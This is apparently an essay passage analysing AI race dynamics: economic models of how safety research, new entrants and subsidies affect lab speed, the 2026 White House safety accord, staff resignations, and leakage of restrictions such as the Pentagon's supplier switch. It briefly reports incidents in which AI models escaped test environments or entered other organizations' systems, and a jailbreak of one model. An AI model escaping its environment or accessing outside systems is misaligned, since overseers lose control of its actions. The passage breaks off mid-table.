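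Trammell's example is a reasonable hypothesis, but it has little evidence behind it. Good evidence would be a lab that judged a model too dangerous to release, trained it with human feedback, and then released it because it now seemed safe. Trammell doesn't offer such a case. When a reader objected that AI companies were not holding back much for safety, he agreed that there was little restraint at the time, though he thought there was a good chance this would change. His answer weakens the example, because a safeguard can't lead companies to hold back less if they are hardly holding back already.

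Examples of restraint are easier to find in 2026. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models while it improves safety, so better safeguards should lead directly to the release of more capable models. This is the purpose of the pause and is not reckless. But an estimate of the safeguards' benefit should subtract the danger from releasing models that would otherwise have stayed inside the company.

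Trammell thinks some safety work invites less of this response. The best case is work that makes a moderately capable system that a lab was going to deploy anyway much safer, but does little for the more powerful system that the lab was afraid to deploy. He adds that there are other good reasons to work on the most powerful systems, which often get less attention. He also suggests measures that don't make the technology itself safer, such as a legal cap on capability, or tests that show a lab its AI is more dangerous than it thought.

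The reader who doubted that labs were restrained also defended technical safety research on the grounds that it helps developers agree on how dangerous AI is. If most developers hold back, the one most likely to press ahead is the one that underestimates the danger, so agreement about the risk may prevent more harm than the research causes by making developers slightly more confident.

### How much Gan's labs give back

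Gan's three racing labs cancel about a quarter of the benefit when the same safety research teaches them 1.25 times as much each month. Gan also works out how they respond to larger improvements:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Labs' new research share | Risk after they speed up | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
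| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

In every case, the labs give back between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement and keep the rest. When safety research is twice as productive, they reach the model's cap on research, which limits how much of the gain they can lose.

The loss is only partial here, unlike in Trammell's unlimited case, partly because the labs have less to gain from speed. The prize stays the same size as capability grows, and extra research saves little time. By Gan's formula, raising the research share from 50 to 61 percent shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 17.

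The labs speed up because, when they learn faster, less danger remains for another month of waiting to remove. But they also speed up if safety research becomes less productive. When Gan makes it a quarter less productive, another month teaches the labs too little to be worth the wait, so they put the maximum 95 percent of their computing power into research and the risk climbs to 89 percent. In this model, then, bad news about safety research does not make the labs more cautious, and withholding a discovery to keep them careful would only increase the danger.

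Competition explains only part of the response. When safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive, the best speed under a common rule for all three labs also rises, from 0.06 to 0.22 percent of computing power, and the risk still falls, from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. Going somewhat faster when it is safer can therefore be sensible even for an industry that takes into account the whole danger to itself.

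Gan also calculates what happens if every lab must put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research instead of 5 percent. If the labs kept to their old speed, Gan's formulas imply that the risk would fall to about 46 percent. But the labs raise their capability research to 75 percent, so the risk falls only to 54 percent. The faster development cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk, much as before.

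That last result also exposes a weakness in the estimate. A lab that puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety and 75 percent into capability research has none left for its customers. In the model this costs the lab nothing, while a real company would lose its income, so Gan may overstate how far labs would speed up. But the model could understate the total loss, because it fixes how much safety work each lab does. A real lab might respond to better outside research by cutting its own, a separate effect that economists call crowding out.

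### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a term for machines far more intelligent than people, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

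The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments or into other organizations' systems. It calls for four layers of control:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and stop them from hacking other systems |
| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
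| Independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

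The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, although two weeks earlier ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei and Sam Altman both thought development needed to slow down.

Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. Its audits could still reduce risk if they led labs to do more or better safety work, though the two calculations above suggest that labs would lose a quarter to a third of that improvement by going faster. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

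In Gan's model, extra safety effort helps most when nobody has managed to limit the race. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent cuts the risk by 21 percentage points while the labs are racing, but by less than 2 points under a common rule, which has already removed most of the danger. Gan did not model audits, though, so we can only guess whether the accord will produce anything close to a fivefold increase in safety research.

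Supporters of audits can reply that a limit on speed needs groundwork. Amodei stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. Companies are unlikely to accept a common speed limit unless someone can check that their rivals obey it. METR's study of Anthropic has since shown that evaluators inside a company can estimate how fast it is progressing. The companies could also negotiate at the regular meetings, though Gan notes that meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

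The accord only partly supports this hope. The outside auditor's job is to assess whether safety controls work, which doesn't require measuring development speed, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. The auditor would learn a lot about a company's safeguards but might be unable to tell a competitor whether the company had slowed down.

Audits can also encourage a company to go faster if they find no serious problems, because that result gives managers a reason to release the model and reassures customers and officials who might have objected. An audit that does find serious problems gives managers a reason to wait, like the tests Trammell recommends. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, and Huang said at the signing that safety is how companies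 earn trust. Companies can use that trust to accept a limit or to argue that they don't need one.

The accord's effect also depends on how the government responds. According to the accord, it may make sense to write its measures into law over time, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering doing so. But Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, declared that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as settled. If other officials come to agree, the accord could delay a common rule on speed, and that delay could easily reduce safety more than the labs would by racing a little faster.

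## Entering the race to make it safer

Some people who did not trust others to build AI safely have founded their own AI developers. They usually reason that powerful AI will arrive whether or not they take part. In their view, a careful developer with its own frontier models can study dangers that outsiders can't and set standards that rivals follow, and one more competitor adds little to a race already under way.

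The argument depends heavily on that last claim. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percent without the new developer, and the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of finishing first with a system that carries a 10 percent risk. If the other developers don't react, the overall risk falls to 17.5 percent. But if the added competition makes them careless enough to raise their risk to about 23.3 percent, the overall risk returns to 20 percent, and any further increase means that entry has made catastrophe more likely.

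### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, probably the strongest AI lab at the time. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

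In its founding statement of December 2015, OpenAI said it would be a nonprofit and would encourage its researchers to publish. It argued that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading institution that put a good outcome for all above its own interests. The statement did not mention Google, but Musk wrote privately to his co-founders in early 2016 that a victory for Google's DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

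Altman was probably right that Google would keep developing AI without him, but his argument that it would happen "anyway" ignored timing. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google and ended up giving it a reason to go faster. Google had shown a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not put it on general release. After ChatGPT appeared, Google hurried out a competitor, and in April 2023 it merged its two main AI labs, which its chief executive said would significantly accelerate its progress.

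The founders' emails also show that OpenAI competed for staff from the first day. Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits huge counteroffers, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wanted to offer even more. By the end of 2018, he was telling his former colleagues that without billions of dollars a year, OpenAI should forget about catching up. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

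Some of that money might have gone into AI even without OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wrote to his bosses in June 2019 that he was worried about Google's lead. Microsoft therefore had its own reason to invest in AI, though OpenAI gave it a quick way to do so.

OpenAI tried to limit the harm it could do by joining the race. In its 2018 charter, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building AGI first. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI still competes with Google and Anthropic, and it seems unlikely to declare that a rival is both careful and close to building AGI.

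### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 essay on its core views, the company argued that researchers need access to models near the frontier, because some dangers may appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. It acknowledged a difficult trade-off, since research motivated by safety could itself hasten the deployment of dangerous technology.

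Amodei calls the other half of the strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises the standard for its whole industry. He defended it in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy. In the reply, which appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he lists steps Anthropic took for safety at a commercial cost, including strict filters against biological misuse and support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular.

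The clearest case of copying is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish similar policies. Rivals also adopted a technique for finding interpretable concepts inside a model. Anthropic published an influential study of it in October 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind released large projects using it in 2024.

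These practices would probably have spread without Anthropic, though perhaps later or in a weaker form. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting scaling policies at the same time, and the British government had asked companies to describe their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Another research group published work on the interpretability technique slightly before Anthropic did.

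Companies can also copy each other in loosening safety standards. In early 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made parts of their safety policies depend on what competitors did, and a year later Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic may have decided this independently, but the order of events doesn't suggest that it was steadily raising its rivals' standards.

The Atlantic reported that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT. This is the best evidence that Anthropic sped up a competitor's release. If the report is right, Anthropic's existence helped start the rush its founders had wanted to avoid.

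Anthropic has also attracted a lot of money. It raised $124 million in 2021, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, an investor who had long warned about AI risk. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin criticizes the company for deals for $500 billion of computing power and for spending heavily on computing to speed up AI research. Amodei answers that these are ordinary business and predate his call for pacing. That may clear him of hypocrisy, but it doesn't reduce the pressure on rivals to match the spending. Without Anthropic, some of its investors would have backed OpenAI or Google instead, so the total it raised is an upper limit on how much it added to AI funding.

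### An argument that every founder can use

Altman and Musk distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Musk started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google, and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each founder could believe that AI was coming anyway and that they would handle it better than the others. They cannot all have been right about being the most careful, and each new company made it more likely that AI would arrive whether or not the next founder joined in.

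Insincerity is a poor explanation for this. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. A founder can sincerely fear AI and still misjudge how much a new competitor will change the others' behaviour.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) questions the assumption that nobody can stop the race. He is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one could do it more safely than competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances. An executive who treats the race as inevitable has a convenient reason not to try.

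### How the number of developers changes the race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, the firms devote more of it to speed and less to safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

A small example shows how firms can keep racing for something that is bad for them on average. Suppose the winner gains 10 units, every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe, and the first AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 6 units (80 percent of 10, minus 20 percent of 10), and losing to a rival is worth −2. With two evenly matched firms, the arrival of AGI is worth 2 units to each on average. With four firms it is worth nothing, and with eight it is worth −1. But each of the eight would much rather win than lose, so none stops. In the real model, the critical number of firms also depends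 on how much safety they give up as competition grows, which this example holds fixed.

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of the other labs'. Gan first assumes that an extra lab adds no danger at a given speed, so four labs together are as hazardous as three. As labs are added, each one is responsible for a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to beat. With two labs, each accepts another month of delay if it cuts the cumulative hazard by 5.0 percentage points. With three labs, the delay has to cut it by 8.3 points, and with four, by 10.6.

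The assumption about hazard matters a lot. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, a new lab makes the industry more dangerous even when no lab changes speed. The last two columns below follow from Gan's formulas for that case, and their values are approximate where they differ from the three-lab baseline.

| Labs | Research share, industry hazard fixed | Risk | Research share, hazard per lab fixed | Risk |
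|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 44% | 83% |

If the hazard per lab is fixed, adding the fourth lab makes the others slow down a little. Each lab is less likely to win the prize, and speeding up by a month improves its chances less, while a catastrophe would still destroy the business it expects to keep. The overall risk still rises because four labs are creating danger instead of three.

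The same formulas give a rough test of the argument for entry. With two labs, the risk is about 55 percent. Adding a third that is perfectly safe itself but moves as fast as the others raises the share the first two devote to research from 34 to 50 percent, and the risk rises to about 60 percent. A developer can therefore increase the overall risk even if its own work is safe.

If the safe newcomer also publishes research that makes the other labs' safety work a quarter more productive, the risk falls to about 51 percent, lower than before it arrived, even though the others speed up further. On these figures, the case for a careful entrant depends much more on how much its rivals learn from it than on how well it behaves. I would not rely on the exact numbers, which depend on Gan's pessimistic baseline, but that ordering seems plausible.

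### Extra resources and a public competitor

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Once AGI arrives, the extra resources make a catastrophe less likely if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely if it is above.

The earlier example suggests why. With two firms, the arrival of AGI is good for a firm on average, even counting the chance that its rival wins. If extra resources bring AGI closer, the firm has less need to hurry and can spend a larger share of its resources on safety. With eight firms, AGI is bad for a firm unless it wins. Bringing AGI closer makes winning more urgent, so the firm shifts toward speed.

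In a small industry, policies that simply restrict computing power could leave less for safety. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A new company that attracts fresh investment into a crowded field also poses a problem, because it adds a competitor and may push its rivals to raise more money too.

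A government project that puts safety first can make private firms more cautious, according to the same account. In the example, a firm's expected loss if a private rival wins is 2 units, because the rival's AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a public project won with an AI that had only a 2 percent chance, the expected loss would be 0.2 units. Firms would have less to fear from losing the race and so less reason to neglect safety.

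Entering the race to make it safer only works if the project has a real chance of winning. A public lab years behind the leaders doesn't change anyone's expectations about who will win, and one that catches up by copying their methods may also copy their risks. The project also has to stay cautious when it falls behind, which is easier for an organisation that doesn't depend on sales. Even then, the strategy reassures only firms that fear a catastrophe, since a firm that mainly fears losing would find little comfort in losing to a government.

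### Backing the more careful competitor

A government or investor can help the most careful existing developer, for instance with cheap computing power, instead of starting a new one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines when this makes a disaster less likely. In the paper's model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, which improves their odds of winning. Higher performance can also make safety harder to achieve, since a stronger system may need more work to control.

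A large enough subsidy to a single developer brings the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about them and spend its cheap computing power on safety. A modest subsidy can instead raise the risk, because the developer that gets it moves slightly ahead and the others give up safety for performance to try to catch up. When better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, halving one developer's costs can be worse than giving no subsidy.

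Whether it helps to subsidise the careful developer depends on what "careful" means. Suppose it means believing that safety is expensive to achieve, and suppose only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the careful developer is better than subsidising the rival equally. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidising the careful developer often makes a disaster more likely. If the loser can also cause a disaster, even a wide difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that helping the careful developer is better.

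"Careful" could also mean that a developer thinks a disaster would be worse. In that case it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer. With a comfortable lead, that developer feels less pressure and can spend more on safety, while its careful rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. If the careful developer gets the subsidy instead, the less careful one cuts corners to keep up.

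Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the model numerically for many combinations of inputs, so the patterns haven't been proven to hold in general. They also don't cover a developer that cares only about safety and doesn't value winning. Still, they fit the present AI industry uncomfortably well, because the leading companies are close together and ordinary investment in the one that seems most careful looks more like the modest subsidy than the overwhelming one. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary, concludes that it is probably much better to attach conditions, such as by offering a discount only to developers that pass a safety audit.

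### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

People who join a careful developer face the founders' question on a smaller scale. Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning helped make today's AI possible, answered it in an open letter on October 8, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that the companies' safety work does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also says each American company tells him it must win because only it would use the technology morally, a claim he rejects.

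A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things*, by the software blogger Antonin (2026), Coxon had joined mainly because of the company's reputation for safety and still considered its safety work sincere. He complained that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He described the colleagues who stayed as nearly resigned to the race, taking it as given and trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

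Some of those who stay also think the danger is large. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that earlier resignations had not drawn such open support from key staff who remained.

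Hubinger wrote before Bengio's letter, so Amodei's October defence of Anthropic comes closer to a reply. If he is right that a company influences its rivals far more from the frontier, it needs good people to keep it there. Some safety work is also hard to do from outside. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, which someone at the company will decide whether or not he works there.

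The effect of leaving an AI company depends on the employee's job. The company loses a little speed when someone who trains more capable models leaves, as Coxon did, but it may not slow down when it loses a safety researcher's work and internal criticism. Bengio could answer that better safety work lets the company release stronger models sooner. In Gan's calculations, however, those releases cancel only about a quarter to a third of the benefit of the safety work, which favours staying for anyone whose work actually reduces the danger.

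Insiders have had some influence, but employees can restrain a company only as long as its managers tolerate them. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing", and 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that popularised it before Amodei took it up. OpenAI later dismissed Wang and two colleagues, Korbak and Balesni. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak in ways that had been normal until then.

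Leaving can also have influence. Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views, by Antonin's count, and *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. Later resignations would presumably draw less attention. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes an option between staying and leaving. Benton thinks competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and he left to join METR, whose evaluators can see inside the companies without helping to build their models.

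Bengio wants people to join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, making it one of the closest examples of the cautious public competitor in the economists' model. Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more, and stresses that it has no shareholders to answer to. OpenAI also began without shareholders, but took on investors when donations could no longer pay for the computing power it needed to keep up with Google.

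## Restrictions that bind some developers and not others

When a rule or a company's own policy limits one developer, other developers may take over some of the work it gives up. Climate economists call this kind of shift leakage. If one country taxes carbon, some of its steel and cement production moves to countries that don't, so emissions rise there while they fall at home. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the reduction in the country with the tax. For AI, it is the share of a restricted activity that moves to actors the restriction does not bind.

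A restriction can leak and still be useful. The outcome also depends on how dangerous the work is in its new place:

change in risk = −x + (ℓ × d × x)

Here x is the amount of activity that stops, measured by the risk it carried, ℓ is the leakage rate, and d is how dangerous each unit is in its new place relative to the old one. The restriction backfires if ℓ × d is greater than 1.

Suppose a rule stops 10 units of activity at one developer, each carrying one unit of risk, and 4 of them move to another developer that is three times as dangerous per unit. The rule removes 10 units of risk and adds 12, so total risk rises by 2. If only 3 units had moved, total risk would have fallen by 1.

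This test applies to a rule that only stops activity. Most safety rules also make the remaining work safer. If the developer in the example still does 90 units of work, and the rule makes each a tenth less dangerous, risk falls by another 9 units and the total change in risk is −7.

Branger and Quirion (2014) reviewed economic models of climate policy and found predicted leakage rates of 5 to 25 percent, with an average of 14. If 14 percent of restricted AI work moved to other developers, it would have to be about seven times as dangerous there to cancel the restriction's benefit. AI work could move much faster than cement production, because a customer can switch to another company's model in an afternoon. But no one has measured a leakage rate for AI, and people who disagree about which developers are careful will also disagree about how much more dangerous the work would be elsewhere.

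Restricted work can move when customers switch suppliers, developers or users go to another country, or a developer shifts its effort to a stage of work that the rule doesn't cover.

### The Pentagon changes supplier

The best-documented case of a customer switching developers is the American military's dispute with Anthropic over limits the company itself had set. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary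 of War, gave the company three days to agree.

The refusal covered fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not all work on weapons or surveillance. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He objected to mass surveillance even where it was legal, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also offered to help the department move to another provider.

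On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A few days later, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. The designation was narrower than his announcement and excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems.

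The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the department was free to choose another supplier. In September, a federal appeals court upheld a designation under a different law by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November.

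OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main terms, which differ from Anthropic's in wording and in enforcement:

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, whether legal or not | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws"; the ban covers purchased personal data |
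| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Other uses | Most earlier restrictions dropped | "All lawful purposes" |
| Enforcement | By contract only; Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, and its cleared staff take part |

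Other companies followed. The U.S. Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, that agreed to provide AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The announcement mentions no limits beyond the law.

Measured by contracts, the leakage rate was therefore close to 100 percent. That is weak evidence about d. DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement, and there is no public evidence that it has used a model from one of Anthropic's rivals for either. As written, OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on what the law and the department's policy require, although OpenAI says the contract ties the limit to the rules in force at signing. But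 OpenAI has some means of detecting a violation, whereas Anthropic had to rely on the military's assurances.

Hegseth had already ordered the department on January 9 to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts, so Anthropic's refusal also did not create the demand that its rivals accepted. If Anthropic had agreed, the military would probably have gotten the same terms from the others, plus one more model without the two limits. The case is strong evidence that a determined customer can get around one developer's restraint, but it does not show that the restraint backfired.

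Some customers moved the other way. The Decoder reported that users angry with OpenAI pushed the Claude app to first place in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by publishing details of its contract. On March 2 it announced the wording about purchased data, which addresses one of Amodei's objections. OpenAI had also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. Anthropic's stand may have tightened a competitor's terms slightly, though OpenAI says it already had the same two red lines.

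The government's punishment could have a larger effect than the lost contracts. A developer considering a limit now has to fear losing civilian agencies and military contractors as customers too. If that fear stops other developers from setting limits, leakage rates won't capture the harm, because no work moves. However, the district court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April despite the ban.

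### Two models withdrawn for 18 days

On June 12 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic for a different reason. It barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the company's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) reports that the government's stated concern was a method of "jailbreaking" Fable 5, or getting it to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on June 30, after what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

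This looks like a natural experiment in leakage, since one developer's best models disappeared overnight while competitors kept operating, but nobody has established how many customers went to a competitor or whether they came back. There are reasons to expect that few left for good. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to an older Claude model. According to DW, the government had also asked OpenAI to release its latest model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners, which restricted access to one obvious alternative. And a business that has built its software around one company's model may choose to wait a few weeks rather than rebuild it. Daily usage figures for Claude and its competitors, split between American and foreign customers, could settle the question.

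The episode may have had a slower effect on foreign customers, who learned that the US government could cut off an American model without notice. A cautious company in Paris or Seoul might now keep a downloadable model in reserve. Nobody can withdraw such a model once it is on the customer's computers, and users can remove its safeguards, so even a small shift to such models could matter. So far this is only a plausible guess.

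### Work that moves abroad

Developers often warn that strict rules will drive AI work to other countries. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, the EU's planned law on AI. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Companies can easily make such threats without following through, so the number of threats is poor evidence of how much work would move.

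Users have moved more readily than developers. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority caused OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italian programmers with programmers in other European countries and found that the Italians' output on the software site GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that hide a user's location. These findings suggest that people quickly got around the ban, but can't show how many returned to ChatGPT and how many used something else.

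There is little evidence on whether laws make developers train their models elsewhere. Companies choose sites for data centres mainly by the price and supply of electricity, land and chips, so it is usually hard to tell how much a safety law contributed to a decision to build abroad. Evidence from carbon pricing is mildly reassuring. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon price had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad. But the price was low in the years they studied, and the EU gave exposed factories many free permits, so the result might not hold for a strict limit on AI.

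Restricted work can also grow abroad even if no developers relocate. If a country limits how much computing power its developers may use, demand for chips falls, and foreign developers can buy them more cheaply. Climate economists describe the same effect with oil, which becomes cheaper for everyone else when one group of countries burns less. A government can try to prevent this by also controlling exports, as the United States does by limiting chip sales to China.

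### When a large market exports its rules

A rule in one place can also make companies more careful everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's main institutions. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Apple gave the iPhone a USB-C port in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline for a common charger, and sold the new design around the world.

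Leakage in the formula is then negative. If a European rule stops 10 units of dangerous activity in Europe and causes companies to give up 5 equally dangerous units elsewhere, ℓ is −0.5 and risk falls by 15.

Bradford argues that this happens when a market is too large to abandon, its regulators are strict and competent, the people they protect can't easily go elsewhere, and making two versions of a product would cost companies more than making one. The EU's rules also apply to anything companies sell there, wherever they make it, so a developer that trains its model in Texas must still follow the AI Act if it wants European customers.

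Whether it is worth making two versions of a product depends on what the rule covers. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to do it twice. A rule about training is therefore likely to affect the model that everyone uses. Switching features on or off by country is much cheaper. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a new model that could process images, and Apple delayed several AI features there. Both companies offered these products in other countries, so the EU's market did not make them safer for Americans. A regulator that wants its rules to spread should target the parts of development that a company does only once.

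### Effort that moves to another stage

A developer can also respond to a rule without relocating, by doing more of its work at a stage the rule doesn't cover. If a law requires safety tests only before a public release, a company can keep a dangerous model in-house and use it to do research. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market. If a law covers only models trained with computing power above a certain amount, a company can stay below the limit and spend more on improving the model afterwards.

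It is difficult to show that this has happened. Companies use models internally for months before releasing them, but they would have reasons to do so even without a law, such as testing them and keeping an advantage over competitors. Better evidence would be a cluster of models just below a legal limit, or internal documents in which a company gives the rule as its reason for changing a plan.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show in theory how a rule on one stage of AI development can reduce safety at another. In their model, a generalist company builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company adapts it for a field such as medicine or law and sells the result.

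First, the regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The generalist then decides how much safety and performance to build into the model. The specialist can add more of each before selling the product, and the two companies share the revenue. Either company can withdraw, and then neither earns anything. Buyers pay for safety as well as performance, so the companies would provide some safety even without a rule.

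In the paper's main example, each unit of safety in the final product earns one unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally. A company that adds z units of safety pays z². Each company adds 0.25 units, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final product therefore has 0.5 units of safety.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.4, which it already exceeds. The generalist can leave out safety altogether, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4 by itself. The generalist saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue. The specialist does no more than the rule requires, so the final safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

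The paper's formulas give these results for different rules, with performance unchanged throughout:

| Minimum safety level | Generalist's safety | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
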